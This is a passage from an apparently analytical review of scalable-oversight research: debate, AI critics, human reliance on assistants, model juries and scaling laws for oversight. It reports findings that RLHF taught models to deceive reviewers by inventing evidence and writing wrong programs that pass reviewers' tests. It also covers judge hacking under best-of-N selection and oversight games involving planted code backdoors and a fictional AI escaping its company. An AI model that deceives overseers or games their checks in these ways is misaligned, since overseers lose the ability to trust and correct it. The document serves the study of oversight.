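| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
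| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The main result is that the share of people answering correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, an increase that remains significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

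But 57.6 per cent is only 53 of 92 people, and guessing would give 46 on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 68 per cent, so this group's final accuracy was not clearly better than chance. Much of the improvement was possible only because the group started well below chance.

The low starting point comes partly from the design. The researchers implanted false beliefs in their model judges, but with people they randomly dropped participants from unbalanced groups until about half held the false general belief. The false specific statements were written to agree with that belief, and only 9 of the 45 people who held it in the main debate group chose the right specific statement before the debate. If the debate had just confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41 to about 50 per cent, more than half of the observed gain.

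Confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because confusion alone would have made people with the correct general belief less accurate. Their accuracy instead rose from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. Accuracy among people with the false belief rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, but most of them were still wrong.

Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question alone before any discussion. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. This gain is smaller than the headline figure but more reliable, because the starting accuracy is close to chance and the final accuracy is clearly above it.

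Whether debate beat consultancy is less certain, because a significant change in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the groups differed significantly. In the main comparison, final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a confidence interval from about −6 to +24. Comparing how much each group changed gives stronger evidence for debate, with p at about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests, but p rises to about 0.1 when all 324 debate judges are included. A group of 80 is too small to settle the question. Average pay also differed, at £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate group, which may have affected how hard people tried.

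Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Someone who had read the debate about American policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such questions was 58.4 per cent, almost the same as in the main debate group. But this is not significantly better than chance, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two accuracies runs from −15 to +13 points.

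These judges were far less accurate than those in the study by Khan and colleagues, who were right 88 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that they had no verified evidence. When one debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and the other denied that such aircraft worked, the judge had no source to consult. Khan and colleagues had also trained and selected their judges, who each saw dozens of debates. Confidence also predicted accuracy better in their experiment. Judges who were at least 75 per cent confident were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in the study by Carro and colleagues.

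The rules may even have made lying harder than usual. The debater with the false statement had to argue consistently with the false general belief, so it had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. A dishonest debater free to choose its own argument could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about American policy.

### Juries

The highest accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues came from combining individual verdicts after the experiments. The researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their answers. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Weighting each answer by the person's confidence gave 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. The improvement after the debate is significant with both methods, and 65.3 per cent is better than chance. Weighting by confidence got only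 two more groups right than a simple majority did, too few to show that it is the better method.

Majority voting also makes debate seem to help individuals more than it does. If three people make independent mistakes, their majority is right 35 per cent of the time when each person is right 40 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when each is right 60 per cent. A gain of 20 points for individuals becomes a gain of about 30 for the group. In the experiment, the groups gained 19 points, while the same 216 people gained 13 as individuals.

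A jury's starting beliefs still mattered. With votes weighted by confidence, juries were right after the debate 86.1 per cent of the time when most members had started with the correct general belief, but only 44.4 per cent of the time when most had started with the false one.

Discussion made people more confident but not more accurate. When groups of two to four talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 per cent, while their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Consultancy had a similar effect, raising confidence from 57 to 73 per cent without improving accuracy. A developer who used reported confidence to decide which verdicts to trust would be misled in both cases.

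### Debaters trained to win, and questions without answers

None of these experiments used debaters trained against the people who judged them. Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments applies some pressure to win, but training over many thousands of debates could apply far more. Michael and colleagues found that in 29 per cent of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the dishonest debater had played to the judge's false intuition. Training would reward this tactic whenever it worked.

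A better debater could therefore deceive the same judges more often, even though they were 88 per cent accurate against today's debaters. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest side may have winning strategies that their debaters did not find. The experiments also left little room for obfuscated arguments, because Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words and a short story contains few places to hide an error.

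The questions also favoured the judges. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the text contained enough evidence to settle each one. Even so, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated about a tenth of the official answers as completely arguable. Judges in all the experiments also knew that one of the two positions was right, so they could often choose one side after catching the other in a lie. This method is less reliable when no expert knows the answer, because both debaters may be wrong.

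In debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95 per cent confident were right only 88 per cent of the time. This result counts against the researchers' hope that judges who cannot follow an argument will at least say they are unsure instead of making a confident mistake.

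## Experiments with people who check AI answers with AI help

Many people who check AI work get help from a single AI assistant instead of two debaters. The assistant may discuss the question, point out faults or suggest answers. This can make a person more accurate, but it can also make them more confident without making them more accurate. If a question has no known answer, a developer can see how confident the person is but can't check whether they are right.

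### Consulting an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues tested sandwiching with a chat model that got about 40 per cent of the questions wrong. One group of participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Another group had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants could ask the model anything they liked. With its help, they did better than they had alone and better than the model:

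| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These averages come from only eight people. The researchers had hired ten but left out the best performer in each group, who did better without help than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People overseeing a superhuman system would get no such feedback.

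On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent with help, and they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On the story questions it rose from 38 to 75 per cent, close to their accuracy. But when the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time on exam questions and 88 per cent of the time on story questions.

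*Confirmation bias* includes a reanalysis of these data, which found that participants were less likely to get an exam question right if they had more than one exchange with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern suggests that skilful questioning was not the main source of the gain. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

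A rough calculation shows that accepting the model's answers instead of guessing could account for the exam result. Suppose people know the answers to 43 per cent of the exam questions and guess among four options on the others. Alone, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57 per cent. If they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and it is right 57.2 per cent of the time, they score about 76 per cent, almost exactly the observed result. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72 per cent, about 5 points below the observed result. That difference could be due to chance, but participants in the story group also checked the model by asking it for quotations and looking them up in the text.

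The strategy works only as long as people know things the model does not. *Confirmation bias* points out that this advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Critics that point out faults

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one to criticise summaries. Reviewers looked for faults in summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. In some summaries, the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with the critiques and 27 per cent without them.

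The planted flaws matter because a reviewer who sees eight complaints may accept more of them, valid or not. The reviewers do not seem to have done this. The writers of the summaries judged valid 71 per cent of the criticisms made with help and 73 per cent of those made without it. Help therefore made people better at finding faults, though they still missed more than half of the planted ones.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model judges whether an answer contains a flaw with how well it explains the flaw in a critique that a person can confirm. The model could detect flaws that it did not explain, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap closes as models get larger. Recognising a bad answer may be easier than saying what is wrong with it, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the model is hiding anything. But a reviewer who learns only that an answer is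 probably flawed has nothing specific to check and has to trust the model's judgement.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. They then rated critiques of the code, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT with RLHF. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the human reviewers made fewer comments.

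CriticGPT invented bugs and flagged trivial issues much more often than people did. Critics that made more comments caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results covered about as many serious problems as the unedited critiques, with fewer false alarms, and were much more thorough than what people wrote alone. The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments but seldom added their own, so they mainly helped by filtering its suggestions.

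This division of work suits short programs, where a reviewer can check a complaint by looking at the line it refers to. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over many lines or several files, where wrong complaints would be harder to filter out.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another reviewer read the answer with the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24 per cent of cases. In a separate check without critiques, reviewers did so for only 6 per cent of answers. Part of the difference arises because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged. There was also no ground truth to show whether the lower ratings were right.

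### Approval without correctness

Unlike a critic, which looks for faults in an answer, a chatbot usually gives reasons to accept its own. Wen and colleagues measured how unassisted reviewers are affected when RLHF improves those reasons. One of their three rewards predicted the verdicts of human judges who had no time limit, and another predicted the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. The third, used for programming, was whether a program passed the two simplest tests in a larger set, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers rely on a few simple tests.

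| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, human verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The reviewers could read the story or run the program, and they tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

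After training, the models defended wrong answers by inventing more believable evidence and making more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. The programs also became harder to read, which made reviewers depend more on their tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

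The model had therefore learned to pass the particular checks that reviewers used. The experiments with summaries and code did not train the answering models against people assisted by a critic, so they do not show whether the benefit would survive such training. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train models on assisted verdicts and examine the results, but this was too expensive. They also warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

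### When the assistant is wrong

An overseer's job is to catch the AI system's mistakes, so the overseer's accuracy matters most on questions the system gets wrong. Xu and colleagues found that showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People adopted the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

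Shi and colleagues tried to reduce this deference by showing people three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, and hiding the model's confidence. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy was only 20.6 per cent with this help, compared with 36.7 per cent without it. When the model's top answer was wrong but the list contained the right one, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11 per cent of the time on a test of detecting deception and 16 per cent on a test about values. Picking at random would have given at least 33 per cent.

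Average accuracy hides most of this harm. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, and help raises people's accuracy by G on those questions and lowers it by L on the rest, the overall change is

aG − (1 − a)L

In the experiment with Sonnet, a was 65.3 per cent, G was 7.3 points and L was 16.1 points. The formula gives a loss of 0.8 points, which matches the observed fall from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. If the model had been right 95 per cent of the time and G and L had stayed the same, the formula would give a gain of about 6 points, but people would still have caught fewer of the model's mistakes than they did alone. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the help caused the changes.

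Showing people the case for the other answer may work better when there are only two options. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference to accuracy overall but improved it on the questions the model got wrong.

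### What persuasion experiments mean for judges

AI systems may also be better than people at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a British policy question in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations. AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

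The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information it provided. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

These experiments did not measure whether people reach correct verdicts. The policy questions had no ground truth, and the participants heard only one side and were not asked to look for errors. The results therefore do not show that an AI system can talk a careful judge into a wrong answer, or that lies would win a debate between two equally persuasive systems, both of which could write long messages quickly.

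But the experiments suggest that judges cannot rely on feeling misled to detect inaccurate claims. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If training rewards a system for changing a judge's mind, making more claims could raise its reward whether or not they are true.

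The findings also suggest that a human expert would be at a disadvantage if a developer asked them to argue against an AI system in front of a judge. A limit on message length could help and would give the judge more time for each claim. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds per claim. The restricted version made about 12 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether people assess claims more accurately when there are fewer of them.

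Most of the change in opinion had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. This fading offers little protection in oversight, because judges usually decide right after reading.

### Claims people can check, and time to check them

Help seems to work better when it gives people evidence to examine. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for fact-checking AI output. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

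A court can issue a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a claim and the case meets certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked these requirements with and without an AI system's recommendations. Without help, people were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. With help, they caught most of its mistakes and did better than the AI alone on most requirements. Accepting wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy by less than accepting right ones raised it. One likely reason is that each requirement is a narrow question the reviewer can settle separately.

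Reviewers also need enough time to check an answer. Those who judged story questions for Wen and colleagues had the whole text but only three minutes, too little to read it and check the model's argument properly. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study had five minutes and could use the time better because they could direct the model to the passage they needed.

Extra time does not help if people spend it looking for support for an answer they already believe. In a second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could then research them online. One group also received GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

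### Combining reviewers who make different mistakes

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Shi and colleagues found that people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of all questions. Anyone who always knew whose answer to use would have been right on 78.0 per cent of them, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone.

It is hard to know when to use the person's answer and when to use the model's. The researchers tested rules based on the confidence of both in 260 combinations of datasets and methods. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the more accurate of the two. Jain and colleagues had more success with fact-checking, where choosing between human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. Such a rule can work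 only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

Several critics together can also find more errors than one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked a range of AI systems to review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The experiment did not count false alarms, but a combined list would include those of every system, and someone would have to sort them from the real errors.

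Even experts may struggle to judge an AI's criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. Three criticisms of the same paper received the same comment: "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." All three still counted as correct. A few comments do not show how often this happens, but a modern paper can combine methods that no single reviewer knows well.

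Reviewers' opinions of AI help are weak evidence of its accuracy. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The respondents may be right, but the survey measured only how accurate the reviews seemed to them.

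In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, meaning information was missing from the paper. Checking the paper claim by claim may not reveal an omission, because every remaining claim can be true.

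## Experiments with weak models judging strong ones

Researchers often use a weaker model instead of a human judge, mainly because it can give far more verdicts. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models for their study of debate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a small model to judge 50,000 versions of a debate about a single question for about $3. Researchers also have more control over a model judge. They can have it assess an answer alone and then again with a critic's help, without remembering the first attempt, and they can choose how much weaker it is than the debaters.

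But model judges have their own biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge it tested, changed 32 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of two answers. People may not share that bias to the same degree, so a method that helps a model judge may not help a person. The debaters in these experiments are existing models that follow instructions and have not been trained on the judge's verdicts.

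### When the judge has the same material

In most experiments with human judges, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. On these, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model.

Debate beat assigned consultancy, a weak baseline, on every task. It also beat direct answering on the tasks with a hidden text, but the results were mixed on the others. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though by less than earlier studies had found.

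These models are now old, but the pattern makes sense. Debaters can help a judge who can't see the text just by quoting from it. If the judge already has all the evidence, they have to help the judge reason about it better, and a judge too weak to solve a problem may also be too weak to tell which debater has solved it.

### What a critic adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this harder case with newer models. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

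The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Both kinds of problem have definite right answers, so the researchers could check every verdict.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For each label, "correct" and "wrong", they calculated

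F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the label "wrong", P is the share of rejected solutions that were wrong, and R is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of 0.41, because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero. A judge that rejects 20 of the 30 wrong solutions and 10 of the 70 correct ones has an accuracy of 80 per cent and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

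Debate raised macro-F1 on three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the solution itself (consultancy → debate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
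| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

On the three pairings where debate helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones as it did without debate. If the verdicts are to serve as rewards, approving fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because each wrong approval trains the model to produce more solutions like it, while a wrong rejection wastes an example.

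The size of the gain depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions, the first Qwen judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, which halved the difference. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable figure for that pairing. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too.

### Why the critic helped some judges and not others

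Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if two conditions hold:

1. The critic is better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone.
2. The judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check and does not merely repeat them.

In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was little or no better than the judge. Its macro-F1 was slightly lower than the judge's for gpt-oss and 0.7 points higher for the smaller Qwen models. Every debater and every judge was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but debate does not help a judge when the critic is no better at checking than the judge is.

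The researchers reviewed samples of transcripts to find out how judges used the critic, and recorded whether the judge had worked through the solution itself. The table gives the results for correct verdicts. With a critic present, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking the solution and summarised what the participants had said. Adding a critic can therefore make a judge do less checking of its own, much as people defer to an AI assistant.

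Three pairings had both a good critic and a judge who would check, and the other two had neither, so the experiment cannot show whether each condition is necessary. Debate helped in the pairings that involved the most capable models, and something else about those models might explain the difference. Elasky and colleagues call their rule a hypothesis that fits five pairings.

Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer who used the critic's opinion as the verdict would have done about as well. The judge is supposed to protect against a critic that is wrong or dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to deceive.

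Rebuttals made almost no difference. On the three successful pairings, a judge that read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as one that read the whole debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Once a judge has checked a specific objection, further repetition from the two sides rarely changes the verdict. On the other two pairings, there was no useful objection for a longer debate to develop. A shorter procedure with one solution, one critique and one verdict would therefore have worked equally well. It may work less well when the verdicts are used to train the debaters, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, because a critic that learns to win may start making false objections that need a rebuttal.

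### Choosing the answers that win

Arcadia Alignment looked for signs of what training would do by using best-of-N, which has a model write many answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest. Like training, this method favours whatever the judge rewards, but it doesn't change the model.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer. A weaker model read each answer with each of its critiques and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. For each answer, the researchers favoured the critiques that lowered this probability the most. They then favoured the answers with the highest probability given those critiques, and checked how often these answers were correct. Some versions had no critic, and others let the proposer reply to each critique.

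They could vary the pressure to win by changing n, the number of answers drawn at random from the pool before the judge's favourite is kept. If the pool contains N answers and rank r = N is the judge's favourite, the chance of ending up with the answer of rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With a pool of 50, the judge's favourite is selected 2 per cent of the time when n is 1, 18 per cent when n is 10 and 33 per cent when n is 20.

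Without a critic, optimising harder against the weak judge made answers to programming problems more convincing but less often correct, a failure called judge hacking. But on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, the same pressure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic largely eliminated judge hacking on the programming problems and also helped with formal proofs in Lean. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

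On programming and puzzles, the proposer did better with debate than when the researchers let it think for as many words as the longest debate contained, so more text alone does not explain the gains. On the proofs, extra thinking worked better than debate.

Choosing the strongest critiques gave no clear improvement over using ordinary ones, although in debate theory both sides should play as well as they can. The researchers suggest that the pressure on the proposer may have been too weak for a better critic to matter. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's reactions to them, and little came from picking the most damaging one.

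In one published example, a critique used a false calculation to persuade the judge, correctly, that a program was wrong. The program had to compute the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network, and it used a formula guessed from one worked case. One critique tested the formula on three points in a line, starting in the middle. It miscalculated the true average as 6, the same as the formula gives, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59 per cent. Another critique tested the same case but put the true average at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this second critique as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on this case, but the true average is 5, since reaching the first end takes one move and reaching the other takes four more on average.

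The same kind of calculation could persuade a judge that a correct program is broken. This may be why rebuttals helped in these experiments but not in those of Elasky and colleagues, whose critics could agree with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment told its critics to attack every answer and never concede, so when the answer was right, the critics' objections were all unfounded and the proposer could correct them.

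The main experiments used only 28 questions, which the researchers picked because Sonnet usually got them wrong. Another 30 questions chosen at random showed similar trends. The debaters could not reason privately before writing, so critics sometimes raised and withdrew several false objections before reaching a real one, which may have made the judge distrust the real objection. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it would not reveal a trick that works on the judge for every question, which a model could discover in real training.

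### The same debates before people and models

Carro and colleagues checked model judges directly by having eight models judge debates on the same topics they had given to people. When the researchers implanted no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debate (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

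The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments, with weaker models, which do not, but the two kinds of judge started with very different accuracy. The models were already right 85 per cent of the time, so they could gain at most 15 points and had much more to lose. The main human group started below 50 per cent and had far more room to improve. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of judge differ than that people learn more from debates.

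The difference between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet suggests that a study's findings from a single model judge may not hold for other models. Carro and colleagues might have concluded that debate works for model judges if they had tested only GPT-5.2, and that it doesn't if they had tested only Sonnet.

### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

A developer would like to know how much stronger than its overseer a system can be before oversight fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to evade it the Houdini. If their ratings in a game are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

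p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 per cent. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins 1 game in 11, or about 9 per cent.

Each model received two ratings for every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, based on its results against all the others. The researchers compared these with the model's general ability, for which they used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected the relationship to have three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model cannot play the game at all and its rating E is flat at a low value E₁. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises in a straight line:

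E = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Above g₂, the model plays perfectly and more ability does not help. Results from a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding to a total and each try to reach 21 first, roughly followed this shape. For most of the other games, the straight line alone was enough to fit the results.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who benefits from more general ability | Overseer succeeds at a 400-point gap |
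| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | Both, the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | The overseer | 9.4% |

The judge's 51.7 per cent success rate in Debate is barely above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, so the judge probably learned little or nothing from the debate. The rate is by far the highest of any game, but random play almost never wins the others.

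The debaters' flat rating is also less reassuring than it seems, because a more capable model argues better for both the truth and the falsehood, and the two effects can cancel out. They might not cancel in real use if some false answers are easier to defend than the true one, a possibility that Engels and colleagues leave aside.

In the programming game, stronger attackers won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. They were no better at hiding the faults that did work. This is mildly good news for overseers, although the programs were short and many of the faults would have been obvious to a person. The models in this study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are much less capable than today's strongest systems, so the percentages are out of date, but the method of measuring them remains useful.

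### Chains of overseers

If a system is too strong for an overseer to supervise directly, developers could work up to it in steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would become the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The success rates in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

The calculation is simplest when a point of general ability is worth one point in the game to each side. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps and a the overseer's advantage when the two sides are equally able. At each step, the system leads by D/n − a points. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success for the whole chain is

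p(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

Suppose D is 800 and a is 400. With one step, the system leads by 400 points and oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two steps, each step is an even contest, so the chance of success is 0.5², or 25 per cent. With four steps, the overseer leads by 200 points at each step and the chance rises to 33 per cent. With six, it falls to 31 per cent, because each extra step is another opportunity to fail.

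If the game gives the overseer no advantage (a = 0), a chain of smaller steps does not help. For the same total gap, one step succeeds about 1 per cent of the time and two steps about 0.8 per cent. Smaller steps make each contest less uneven, but the overseer is still the weaker side every time. The design of the oversight game therefore matters more than the number of steps.

These calculations extend linear trends beyond the models Engels and colleagues tested. They also treat each step as independent, though a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more or less likely. The theory also assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won the game. But catching one hidden fault in a program doesn't make the model that planted it safe to use as the next overseer, so something else, such as further training, would have to do that.

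### Why a panel of similar judges adds little

Replacing a single unreliable weak judge with a majority vote of several helped human juries in experiments by Carro and colleagues, but no panel of three to seven model judges produced a significant improvement.

Voting works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured how correlated the errors were when the same model judged each pair of answers several times. On the LLMBar test, the correlation was above 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and lower, but still high, for the MiniMax models (0.664 to 0.706).

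To predict how a jury will do, the paper gives each question its own probability that the judge gets it right. If errors are independent, this probability is the same for every question. If they are strongly correlated, it is close to 1 for some questions and close to 0 for the rest, so that asking again usually produces the same verdict. Voting can change the outcome only on the few questions where the judge wavers. Applied to a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time, this model gives the following results:

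| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of a majority of three |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

The model typically predicted the accuracy of real juries to within 1 percentage point, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically 8 or 9 points off. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five.

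The models in a mixed jury also share mistakes. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, and found an even smaller benefit from voting. They formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges, each of which was right nearly 90 per cent of the time. Voting added only 0.06 per cent, whereas the majority would have been right about 97 per cent of the time if the judges' errors had been independent.

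Those judges had the reference answer, so their task was easier than real oversight and their shared errors may have different causes. Some may not be the judges' errors, because a mistake in the reference answer would make all the judges look wrong. But judges without a reference answer have to rely more on what they learned in training, and models trained on similar text could easily share misconceptions.

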